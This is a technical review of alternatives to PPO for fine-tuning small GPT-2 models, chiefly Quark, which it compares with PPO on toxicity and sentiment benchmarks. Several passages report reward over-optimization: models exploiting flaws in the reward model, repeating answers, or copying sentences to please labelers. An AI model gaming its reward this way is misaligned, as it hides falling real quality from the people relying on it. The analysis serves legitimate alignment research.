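# Alternatives to PPO tested on small language models: Quark, implicit language Q-learning and conditional pretraining

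## How PPO trains a language model, and why researchers looked for something simpler

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. Pretraining sets the probabilities by making the model imitate a very large body of text, mostly from the web, so a pretrained model reproduces what the web contains, including insults. Reinforcement learning can then shift the model towards text that scores higher on a reward function that people choose, which can be anything that gives a text a score. From about 2019 the usual algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In 2022 and 2023 several academic groups tried to get the same result with simpler methods, mostly on the small GPT-2 models that OpenAI had released in 2019. Their methods included Quark, which labels the model's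 own samples by score; implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed set of scored text; and conditional pretraining, which puts score labels into the pretraining text.

### Sample, score, update

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of PPO to GPT-2 and shows the cycle in a simple form. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 received short excerpts from books and continued each one for 24 tokens. A reward model scored each continuation, for instance for how happy it was, and PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring continuations more probable. The adjusted model then wrote the next batch, and the cycle repeated through 2 million continuations. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer that produced a number, trained on about 5,000 human choices of the best continuation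 out of four. Labelers preferred the tuned model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximize expected reward will put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a flawless reward function, because the objective doesn't reward variety. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on reward alone, it produced strings of loosely cheerful words with no grammar.

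The standard restraint is a KL penalty. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of the original and r(x) for the score of a text x. The objective is then

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over texts that π writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over those same texts, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π produces text to which π₀ gives little probability. The coefficient β sets how much reward must be gained to justify a given amount of drift.

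This objective has an exact ideal solution, the distribution

p(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

in which Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms: log π₀(x) + r(x)/β equals log p(x) + log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The first term does not depend on π, so J is highest when the second is zero, at π = p. The ideal model is therefore the original one with its probabilities reweighted by exponentiated reward. Suppose the original model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the rude reply scores 0 and the polite one 1. With β = 1, the probability of the polite reply rises to about 23%. With β = 0.25 it rises to about 86%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

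Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing the target p and finding a way to approximate it are separate problems. PPO is one way to approximate p, and any other algorithm that gets close to p does the same job. PPO does not always get very close. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal reward for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

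### What PPO does inside the update

The simplest way to update a model on scored samples is a policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the reward expected after that token minus the reward expected before it. PPO estimates the latter with a value function, also called a critic, which trains alongside the language model to predict the remaining reward.

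Samples are expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the plain gradient often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy was to maximize

E[min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)],

where A is the advantage and q is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that drew the sample. With ε = 0.2, once an update has made a good token 20% more probable, pushing it further earns nothing. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty the average was −0.39, dragged down by a disaster on one task.

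Clipping limits how far one round of updates moves the model from where it was before that round. Many small moves can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

### What it costs

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists the four networks that PPO usually keeps in memory: the policy (the language model being trained), a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty, the reward model, and the critic. It puts PPO's memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on chosen examples. For Llama 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, it estimates 220 gigabytes at a batch size of one. Some set-ups need fewer networks in memory. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for this kind of training, counts three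 copies, since the critic can share the policy's network. If the reward model is a toxicity classifier on a remote server, it uses no local memory.

Memory use was easier to reduce than training time. Santacroce and colleagues cut memory to 68 gigabytes by training only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the weights. Training was still slow because a model generates text one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each, whereas an update processes all the tokens of a finished text together. In their LoRA runs, the inference side of PPO took 17.23 seconds per sample and the update took 1.52. Havrilla and colleagues found that sampling could take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that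 generation still takes up much of each training step in current systems, from 49% on a workload with comparatively short responses to over 90% on workloads with long ones. The share grows with output length, so it may have been smaller in a GPT-2 experiment with brief continuations.

PPO and Quark are online methods, which generate and score new text as the model changes. Quark drops PPO's critic but still has to generate text during training. ILQL and conditional pretraining avoid this because they are offline and train on a fixed set of scored text. However, they can learn only from text that has already been written or sampled, and if the model drifts into a new kind of bad output, there are no new scores to correct it.

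Other methods have since largely replaced PPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls direct preference optimization (DPO) the most widely adopted approach for training on human preferences. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Among reinforcement learning methods, *WildTrace* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as widely used. GRPO keeps PPO's sampling loop but replaces the critic with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. But a carefully tuned version of PPO can still match or beat DPO on hard alignment tasks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

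### Why GPT-2

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest fits comfortably on one graphics card along with the extra copies PPO needs. Ziegler and colleagues released their training code only for that size. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of text games and simulated dialogues for testing reinforcement learning, used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters so that researchers with little computing power could take part. Larger open models existed, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J from 2021, but Meta's LLaMA models arrived only in 2023. That year, Havrilla and colleagues still described academic work on human feedback as held back by a lack of open training software and datasets. Researchers also stayed with GPT-2 partly out of habit, and a group that used the same model and prompts as earlier papers could copy their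 baseline scores instead of rerunning the baselines.

The memory argument for replacing PPO is weakest at the small model sizes used in most of the experiments. Experiments on small models can still test fairly well whether a simpler method reaches the same reward, and whether it does so more reliably.

### Four ways to use scored text without a policy gradient

The crudest is to filter. Choose a threshold t, discard every text that scores below it, and continue ordinary training on the rest, maximizing

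Σ log π(x) over the texts with r(x) > t.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this filtered behavioural cloning. It needs no new training algorithm, but the model learns nothing from the discarded texts, and every text that is kept gets the same weight, whether it is excellent or only passable.

Weighting avoids the hard cut. Reward-weighted regression keeps every text and maximizes

Σ exp(r(x)/β) · log π(x).

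If the texts come from the original model π₀, the best possible solution is again the distribution p, so in principle a weighted training loss is enough to reach PPO's target. Advantage-weighted regression does the same token by token, with weights exp(A/β), so that a good sentence inside a bad text can still get credit. But because the weights are exponential, a handful of samples can determine the whole update. At β = 0.1, a text with score 1 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as a text with score 0.

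Conditioning turns the score into part of the input. Each text gets a label c(x) according to its score, the model trains on all of them by maximizing

Σ log π(x | c(x)),

and at the time of use the label for high scores goes in front of the prompt. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trace this idea to two sources. One is the control code: a marker placed before a text to name its style or content, which the language model CTRL used to steer its writing. The other is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues published in 2021. It treats reinforcement learning as next-token prediction. The model reads recorded sequences of situations and actions, each with the total reward that followed, and learns to predict the actions. Asked to continue from a high reward, it predicts the actions that would go with one. The original Decision Transformer was an offline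 method.

Bayes' rule connects conditioning to the formulas above. When conditioned on the high label, a model that has learned the labels perfectly samples from a distribution proportional to π₀(x) · P(high | x), which is the original model reweighted by how likely each text is to carry that label. If the label marks the top fifth of scores, conditioning has the same target distribution as filtering to keep only the top fifth. The hope is that conditioning produces a better model than filtering, because the model also trains on the other four fifths and learns what distinguishes them from the top fifth.

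The remaining option is to learn a value function and steer with it while the model writes. Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after adding token a to the text s, and V(s) is the expected reward from s alone. The model then samples the next token with probability proportional to

π₀(a | s) · exp(α · (Q(s, a) − V(s))),

with α setting the strength of the push. ILQL works in this way. PPO also has a value function but needs it only during training, whereas here it must run for every token the finished system writes, and Havrilla and colleagues had to build separate generation code for it.

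### Four meanings of "unstable"

Papers that propose a replacement for PPO nearly always call PPO unstable, and the word covers several complaints that call for different evidence.

The most common problem with PPO is its sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. Havrilla and colleagues call reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle" in this respect. They got good results from PPO with batches of at least 128 samples, rewards divided by a running estimate of their spread, and a learning rate one-tenth of that used for supervised fine-tuning. An algorithm this sensitive can still work well once someone finds the right settings.

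Results can also vary between random seeds when the settings stay the same. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value. When methods are compared using one run each, one may get a higher reward only because it drifted further from the original model.

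A run can also collapse partway through, with reward falling or the output losing its variety. Clipping is meant to prevent oversized updates, which are one cause of collapse, but there are others. Abdulhai and colleagues still saw unstable PPO runs after tuning the KL coefficient and adding a supervised loss. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites an early GRPO project that also had instability and a collapse in the variety of outputs.

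In reward over-optimization, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, because the model has found text that the reward function overrates. On questions from the StackExchange forums, Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO exploited flaws in the reward model, and their tuned models often ended up repeating their answers. Human judgement can fail similarly. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize, it learned to copy whole sentences, 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the result to human-written summaries in 84% of cases, perhaps because copying is easy to check for. A KL penalty may protect against over-optimization less than it seems to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased measured reward at a given distance from the original model, but not true reward.

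A simpler algorithm can plausibly help with the first three complaints. It is less likely to fix over-optimization, since any method that gets close to p for a faulty reward function will reproduce the fault. An offline method may be somewhat safer because it does not search for new text that exploits the fault.

### The toxicity test

Much of the evidence on GPT-2 comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 sentence openings meant to draw toxic continuations out of a language model. Google's Perspective API scores each continuation by how likely it is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Following an earlier paper's protocol, Lu and colleagues tested on 10,000 nontoxic prompts and had each model write 25 continuations per prompt.

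Two measures summarize the result. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic, by convention a score of 0.5 or more. The untuned GPT-2-large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520. A model can have a toxicity probability this high even if few of its continuations are toxic. If all prompts were alike, a 3% chance of toxicity in each continuation would give a toxicity probability of about 0.53. Both measures depend on rare bad outputs, which is sensible for safety but also makes them sensitive to how widely a model's samples vary, so a model that writes nearly the same harmless sentence 25 times will do very well.

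Perspective also has known social biases, and Google revises it over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. The Quark experiments used it as both the training reward and the test, so a low score shows only that Perspective rates the model's text as inoffensive. The claim that the model writes less offensive text depends on human ratings.

Since a model could avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, papers also report perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a second language model to predict. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the second model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 11 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Lu and colleagues measured perplexity with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, and text from the untuned GPT-2-large scored 11.31. Lower perplexity usually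 means more fluent text, but GPT-2-XL was trained on the same data as the models being evaluated, so text that still sounds like GPT-2 gets a lower score. Repetitive text also scores low because it is easy to predict, so the same tables include a diversity score, which is the number of distinct two- or three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

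## Quark against PPO on toxicity and sentiment

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning) applies conditioning in a loop. The improved model generates each new batch of text, so text needs a higher reward to get the top label as training goes on. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO on making GPT-2-large less toxic and on making its text more positive or more negative. They also used Quark to reduce repetition, but ran no PPO baseline for that task.

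### One round by hand

Before training, Quark adds K new tokens to the model's vocabulary, r₁ to r_K, which name reward quantiles from worst to best. It also fills a data pool with continuations that the original model wrote for the training prompts, each stored with its score. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Put the top token r_K in front of each training prompt, sample a continuation, score it and add it to the pool.
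2. Sort the whole pool by score, cut it into K equal parts and give every text the token of its part.
3. Train on batches from all K parts, with each text's own token in front of its prompt and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

At test time, Quark puts the top token in front of every prompt. For the toxicity task, Lu and colleagues used K = 5 and trained for 8,000 steps on batches of 128, sampling once every 500 steps for a total of 16 rounds.

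In a made-up example, the pool holds ten continuations scored on a scale from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless), with an average of 0.705. With K = 5, each token gets two of them, as the middle column below shows. The model trains on each token's texts equally often, so an insult that scored 0.08 gets as much training as a courteous sentence that scored 0.97, but the model learns to write the insult after r₁. Sampling with r₅ then produces ten new continuations, which average 0.915. The right-hand column shows how the labels move after Quark adds these to the pool and sorts it again.

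| Token | First ten scores | All twenty scores |
|---|---|---|
| r₅ | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 |
| r₄ | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 |
| r₃ | 0.86, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 |
| r₂ | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71 |
| r₁ | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.30, 0.08 |

The old continuation that scored 0.95 has dropped from r₅ to r₄ because a text now needs 0.97 to reach r₅. This rising threshold lets Quark improve beyond offline conditioning, which can at best reproduce the top fifth of a fixed set of text. Quark also keeps training on its old samples, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few updates.

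Quark sorts replies without accounting for the prompt. A mild reply to a very provocative prompt may land in a middle quantile even if it is about the best reply that prompt allows, while a dull reply to a harmless prompt lands in the top one. PPO corrects for this by comparing each reward with its critic's prediction for that prompt. Quark has no critic, so its labels mix the quality of the reply with the difficulty of the prompt.

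### The loss and the two KL penalties

Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and r_k for its token. Quark maximizes the average over the pool of

log π(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ KL(π₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k)),

drawing k uniformly from 1 to K. The first term is ordinary next-token training with a label in front. The second goes through the continuation one position at a time and compares the full next-token distribution of the original model, which never sees the label, with that of the model in training. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for the toxicity task.

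PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for each token. The penalty for sampling token a after the text s is β · log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)), and the reward for the whole text is added at the last token. The average penalty over the model's own samples is β times KL(π ‖ π₀), which has the two models in the opposite order from Quark's formula.

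The difference is easiest to see with only two possible next words, one kind and one rude. Say the original model gives them 60% and 40%, and the model in training gives them 90% and 10%. Quark computes

0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

PPO estimates the KL penalty from only the word it samples. Nine times in ten that is the kind word, and the log-ratio is log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. One time in ten it is the rude word, and the log-ratio is log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39, so the penalty becomes a bonus. The average is 0.23, the correct value of KL(π ‖ π₀), but neither word alone gives a value close to it. Lu and colleagues suggest that computing the divergence exactly may make Quark easier to optimize.

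The order matters most when a word nearly disappears. If training cuts the rude word to 0.1%, PPO's divergence rises to 0.50 and cannot exceed 0.51 in this example. Quark's rises to 2.09 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Quark's formula therefore penalizes dropping anything that the original model would say, while PPO's mostly penalizes saying things that the original model would not. PPO's order looks more convenient for removing insults.

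Quark's formula also has a simple ideal solution. The part of the divergence that depends on π is −Σ π₀ · log π, so at each position the model is fitting a blend of two distributions. If q_k is the next-token distribution among the texts labelled r_k, the best possible π is

(q_k + β · π₀) / (1 + β).

With β = 0.05, Quark's target is a mixture of about 95% labelled text and 5% original model. This target changes whenever the pool changes. PPO's ideal solution is the original model reweighted by exponentiated reward, which stays fixed during training. The two algorithms would therefore produce different models even if both worked perfectly.

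The published Quark models may not have used this penalty. The appendix includes a few lines of code for the loss, written with PyTorch, a neural network library. According to PyTorch's documentation, *KLDivLoss* takes the log-probabilities of the approximating model first and those of the target second. The printed code passes the original model first and the model in training second, which gives KL(π ‖ π₀), the same order as PPO. It also uses the default setting, which averages over every word in the vocabulary as well as every position, making the penalty tens of thousands of times smaller. Lu and colleagues say that their experiments used a batched version of this code, which may have differed in the order or the averaging. In either order, Quark calculates the penalty exactly, while PPO estimates it from a noisy sample, but the blend formula holds only for the loss as stated in the paper.

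### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested on the 10,000 nontoxic ones. They also tested the models on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts that neither algorithm had trained on. The two diversity figures are for two-word and three-word sequences.

| Test set | Measure | GPT-2-large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
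| RealToxicityPrompts | Average maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| | Toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| | Perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| | Diversity | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| WritingPrompts | Average maximum toxicity | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| | Toxicity probability | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| | Perplexity | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |
| | Diversity | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.85 |

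Quark and PPO both did far better than the older methods in the same comparison. The best older method on RealToxicityPrompts was DExperts, which uses two additional language models to steer the main model as it generates text. DExperts had a toxicity probability of 0.128 and a perplexity of 32.41, so its text was also much less fluent by this measure.

On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark's lead over PPO is small compared with the reduction in toxicity that both achieved. PPO achieved 93% of Quark's reduction in average maximum toxicity. Out of 10,000 prompts, about 440 drew at least one toxic continuation from the PPO model and about 350 from the Quark model. If all prompts were equally likely to draw a toxic continuation, 0.18% of PPO's continuations and 0.14% of Quark's would be toxic. The difference in toxicity probability is 0.009, which is probably too large to be due to the choice of prompts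 and samples, since that would typically shift it by about 0.003. But the table has only one run of each algorithm, and a second run of either could have come out differently, so the result shows only that one trained model was less toxic than another.

Quark's advantage over PPO was clearer on the story prompts from WritingPrompts, where its toxicity probability was less than half of PPO's. That probability was also lower than Quark's on RealToxicityPrompts, even though the untuned GPT-2 was more toxic on the story prompts.

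Quark also had lower perplexity on both test sets, so it did not reduce toxicity by giving up fluency. But the table shows only one setting of each algorithm, and the KL coefficient β trades fluency against reward in both. A fairer comparison would train each at several values of β and plot toxicity against perplexity. Lu and colleagues varied β for Quark but published no such curve for PPO, so a different setting of PPO might have matched Quark's numbers.

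Human raters then compared pairs of continuations, with three raters for each pair. They could call a pair even, and usually did.

| Raters preferred (Quark – PPO) | RealToxicityPrompts | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| As less toxic | 12% – 12% | 15% – 8% |
| As more topical | 22% – 14% | 32% – 17% |
| As more fluent | 28% – 18% | 32% – 20% |

Quark and PPO tied in the human ratings of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, according to Lu and colleagues' table, although they write that raters found Quark's text less toxic than that of every baseline on both test sets. The tie is not good evidence that the two models are equally toxic, because the raters saw continuations for only 100 prompts. If well under 1% of each model's continuations were toxic, most pairs were two harmless sentences. A test of that size could confirm that both models were much less toxic than GPT-2, but was unlikely to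 detect a difference between them.

The preferences for topicality and fluency are more informative, because every pair tests them. They all favor Quark, as do the perplexity scores. The samples are still small. The paper reports 1,200 toxicity comparisons across six pairings of models, which leaves at most 200 for Quark against PPO on either test set. A 28% to 18% split of 200 comparisons is 56 against 36, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty if raters had no real preference.

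### Sentiment

The sentiment task used prompts from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. A small classifier trained on sentences from film reviews supplied the reward and also scored the test. Lu and colleagues trained one model to be positive and another to be negative, then tested each on neutral prompts and on prompts that tend to lead to the opposite sentiment. The table gives the share of continuations with the intended sentiment.

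| Task | GPT-2-large | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text from negative prompts | 0.00% | 43.13% | 46.55% |
| Positive text from neutral prompts | 50.02% | 94.10% | 95.00% |
| Negative text from positive prompts | 0.92% | 67.78% | 72.50% |
| Negative text from neutral prompts | 49.98% | 96.35% | 97.25% |

GPT-2's near-zero scores come from how the benchmark sorts its prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains that a prompt counts as negative if GPT-2 itself continues it negatively.

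Quark leads PPO in all four rows, by 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points, and its perplexity is again slightly lower (14.54 against 15.16 for positive text, 14.72 against 15.54 for negative). Here the human ratings agree with the automatic ones. Raters found Quark's text more positive in 16% of comparisons and PPO's in 6%. When the target was negative text, they found Quark's more negative in 37% and PPO's in 21%. They also preferred Quark on topicality and fluency for both positive and negative text.

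The published samples suggest one reason for the topicality scores. Of the three continuations shown for the positive PPO model, one turns into a complaint about "this film" and another is about an actor playing a role, although neither prompt mentions films. None of Quark's three does this. The reward classifier was trained on the sentiment of film reviews, so the PPO model may have learned to write like a reviewer because such text received higher rewards. That would be mild reward over-optimization, but three hand-picked samples are very weak evidence for it.

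### How strong the PPO baseline was

Lu and colleagues took most of their baselines from an earlier paper but had to build the PPO baseline themselves. The comparison with PPO therefore depends on how well they tuned it, and they give few details. For Quark, the appendix lists the hyperparameters and describes a grid search over the number of quantiles (2 to 10), the KL coefficient (0 to 0.3) and the number of sampling rounds (1 to 16). For PPO, the paper refers readers to the same appendix, which describes the algorithm in one sentence and reports no settings or search. The readme for their released code covers Quark on all three tasks but does not mention PPO.

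PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, so this missing information matters. A group that spends its tuning effort on its own method can easily beat a default version of PPO by a few points. PPO beat every older method on RealToxicityPrompts by a wide margin, so the baseline wasn't broken, but it may still have been mediocre. On neutral prompts in the sentiment task, PPO scored 94.10%, slightly below the 94.46% that DExperts reached without training on the classifier.

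Lu and colleagues also report no error bars. In the required NeurIPS checklist, they say they lacked the computing resources to run enough random seeds. With a single run, a lead of 0.009 in toxicity probability or 0.9 points in sentiment could come from the seed. Quark's lead is more credible because it appears on both toxicity test sets, in both directions of sentiment and on perplexity throughout. These results are not fully independent, because the same toxicity models produced both sets of toxicity scores, but each algorithm had at least three separate training runs (one for toxicity and two for sentiment), and Quark led in all three.

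Quark and PPO were both trained with the scorer that later graded them. This gives neither an obvious advantage over the other, but it helps both against the older methods, most of which were not trained with it. If either is better at finding text whose toxicity the scorer underestimates, it will have a lower toxicity score in the table.

The paper's introduction says that Quark unlearns unwanted behaviour "more stably than alternative methods", but the paper gives no direct evidence for this. In its curves, Quark's toxicity falls steadily in every quantile and its repetition reward climbs steadily, so Quark did not collapse in those runs. The paper shows no PPO curves for comparison and no spread over seeds for either algorithm, and the one PPO run it reports on each task worked. The rest of the argument rests on general reasons for expecting PPO to be fragile, such as its clipping range,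 adaptive KL schedule and critic. Those reasons are plausible, since a method without these parts has fewer settings that can go wrong.

The claim that Quark trains faster has a similar problem. Each toxicity or sentiment run took about 100 GPU-hours on four graphics cards, but the paper gives no time for PPO. It is clearer that Quark uses fewer parameters, because it doesn't train a critic.

### Which later papers ran the comparison again

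Several of the later tables reprint the original numbers, so a figure that appears in several papers may have been measured only once. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, reprinted the toxicity scores of PPO and Quark in their main table and cited the source. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, did the same for toxicity and sentiment. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small reward model to adjust its word choices.

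Toxicity scores copied from earlier papers may not be comparable with new ones because Google keeps retraining Perspective, the API that assigns them. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that scoring the same models at different times leads to different conclusions. Deng and Raffel therefore rescored the outputs of GPT-2 and the older baselines in May and June 2023. GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.257, and that of DExperts from 0.128 to 0.021. They kept the 2022 values for PPO and Quark, reasoning that training against the new Perspective would have produced different models. After this partial rescoring, DExperts has a lower toxicity probability than Quark in their table (0.021 against 0.035), but the comparison means little because the two scores come from different versions of Perspective.

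The original Quark table probably has a milder form of the same fault. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but copied the GPT-2 row (0.527 and 0.520) and the other baselines from the earlier paper. Some of the drop from GPT-2 to Quark may therefore reflect a change in the scorer. The PPO and Quark results were both new in 2022, so comparing them is safer.

Liu and colleagues trained their own PPO model for the sentiment task under slightly different conditions and report that it performed about as well as the original, so the PPO sentiment figures seem to be reproducible. They also kept the critic, which PPO users normally discard after training, and used it in a Monte Carlo tree search that looks several words ahead during writing. This raised the share of continuations with the intended sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative.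 Quark's lead over PPO on the same kinds of prompts is much smaller, at 3 to 5 points, though the comparison is not like for like because the search makes writing slower.

Two papers contain new toxicity results for both algorithms. In the table below, each cell gives PPO first and Quark second.

| Paper | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (2022) | 0.218 / 0.196 | 0.044 / 0.035 | 14.27 / 12.47 |
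| Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) | 0.125 / 0.138 | 0.029 / 0.031 | 12.47 / 11.94 |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | 0.288 / 0.237 | 0.130 / 0.118 | 18.22 / 17.23 |

Li and colleagues proposed a method that rewards individual tokens, and say they implemented PPO and Quark for comparison. They built their reward from a classifier trained on public comment data and used Perspective only for the test. If their PPO and Quark baselines used the same reward, this would explain why both did worse than in 2022, and it would mean that Quark still beat PPO when trained with a different scorer. However, some of their numbers look copied. Their PPO scores for positive sentiment, 43.13 and 94.10, match the 2022 values to the second decimal, but the perplexity beside them differs. On WritingPrompts, two of their other baselines have the same pair of toxicity scores, 0.442 and 0.363, as each other and as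 a third method in 2022. This replication therefore deserves little weight.

The 2023 adapter experiment is more useful, and it found the opposite result on toxicity. Lu, Brahman and colleagues froze GPT-2-large and trained a second copy of it as an adapter. To choose each word, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The group normally trained the adapter with Quark but also tried PPO, using the same benchmark and Perspective reward as before. PPO's adapter had the lower average maximum toxicity, and Quark's had the lower perplexity. The toxicity probabilities, 0.029 and 0.031, are too close to distinguish. Ximing Lu was the first author of both papers, so the reversal can't be explained by a rival group implementing Quark carelessly. The adapter may suit PPO because the frozen model still influences each word choice, which limits how far the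 text can drift. A better-tuned PPO would also explain the reversal. Quark's lower toxicity in 2022 does not seem to be a general advantage of the algorithm, but its better fluency appears in all three comparisons.

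## Which parts of Quark produced its gains

Quark's low toxicity could come from its reward tokens, its repeated sampling of new text with the highest-reward token, or its KL penalty. Lu and colleagues tested this by changing one part at a time and retraining GPT-2-large on the toxicity task. They scored these runs on validation prompts, so the full method's scores differ slightly from its test results.

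### Reward tokens and fresh samples

| Source of new samples | Training text | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the top token (full method) | All quantiles | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Current model with random tokens | All quantiles | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | All quantiles | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Current model with the top token | Best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
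| Current model without tokens | Best quantile only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

When all new samples came from the original model, the pool grew but its quality stayed the same. This approximates offline training and isolates the effect of the reward tokens. The toxicity probability was 0.183, against 0.035 for the full method. The untuned GPT-2-large scored 0.520 on the test prompts, so the tokens alone achieved roughly 70% of the full reduction. The remaining reduction is still important. If all prompts were alike, about 2.9% of the untuned model's individual continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.8% of the offline model's and 0.14% of the full method's.

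Fresh samples helped only when they came from the top token. Sampling from the current model with random tokens was hardly better than sampling from the original model. This is because the pool consists of equal parts r₁ to r₅. A model that has learned its labels well will reproduce the same mixture if it samples with each token equally often, so the top fifth of the pool never improves.

Quark therefore depends on being an online algorithm. Because it keeps training on its old samples, it is also off-policy, whereas PPO is on-policy.

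The offline run did worse than a model that followed the r₅ label exactly would have. If only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, the least toxic fifth contains practically none, so such a model would almost never write a toxic sentence. Models trained on labels like this are known to follow them imperfectly. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that models conditioned on a requested advantage often choose actions that fall short of it.

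One explanation for the first three rows of the table is that the token sometimes has no effect, and the model then writes as if drawing from the whole pool. The offline model's 0.8% would mean that this happens a little over a quarter of the time. Sampling with the top token makes the whole pool less toxic, so the model's text is less toxic even when the token has no effect. The other two sampling schemes leave the pool as toxic as before.

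### What the low-reward text contributes

Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity probability, 0.014. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. This loss of variety may explain part of the drop in toxicity.

Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and a rough calculation supports this. The model trains on 64,000 examples in its first 500 steps. If the pool at that point holds one continuation for each of the 85,000 training prompts, the best fifth has 17,000 texts, and a model trained only on those sees each one almost four times on average. With all five quantiles, it sees each text less than once on average. The low-reward text is mostly ordinary GPT-2 prose, so it provides varied examples of fluent writing, and the reward token has to convey only the difference between good and bad examples.

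The drawback is that the low tokens still produce the most toxic text at the end of training. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing these tokens' parameters before releasing a model, but concede that this would not fully solve the problem, since the rest of the network would be unchanged.

The run without tokens is harder to interpret. It also trained on only the best quantile, and its toxicity probability was 0.146. Its average maximum toxicity was 0.263, more than double the 0.115 of the run with tokens. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that control tokens are useful. But when a model trains only on the best quantile, the same token precedes every text and carries no information, so removing it should change little. The two runs probably differed in some other way that the paper does not describe, so they don't provide a clean comparison between Quark and repeated filtering.

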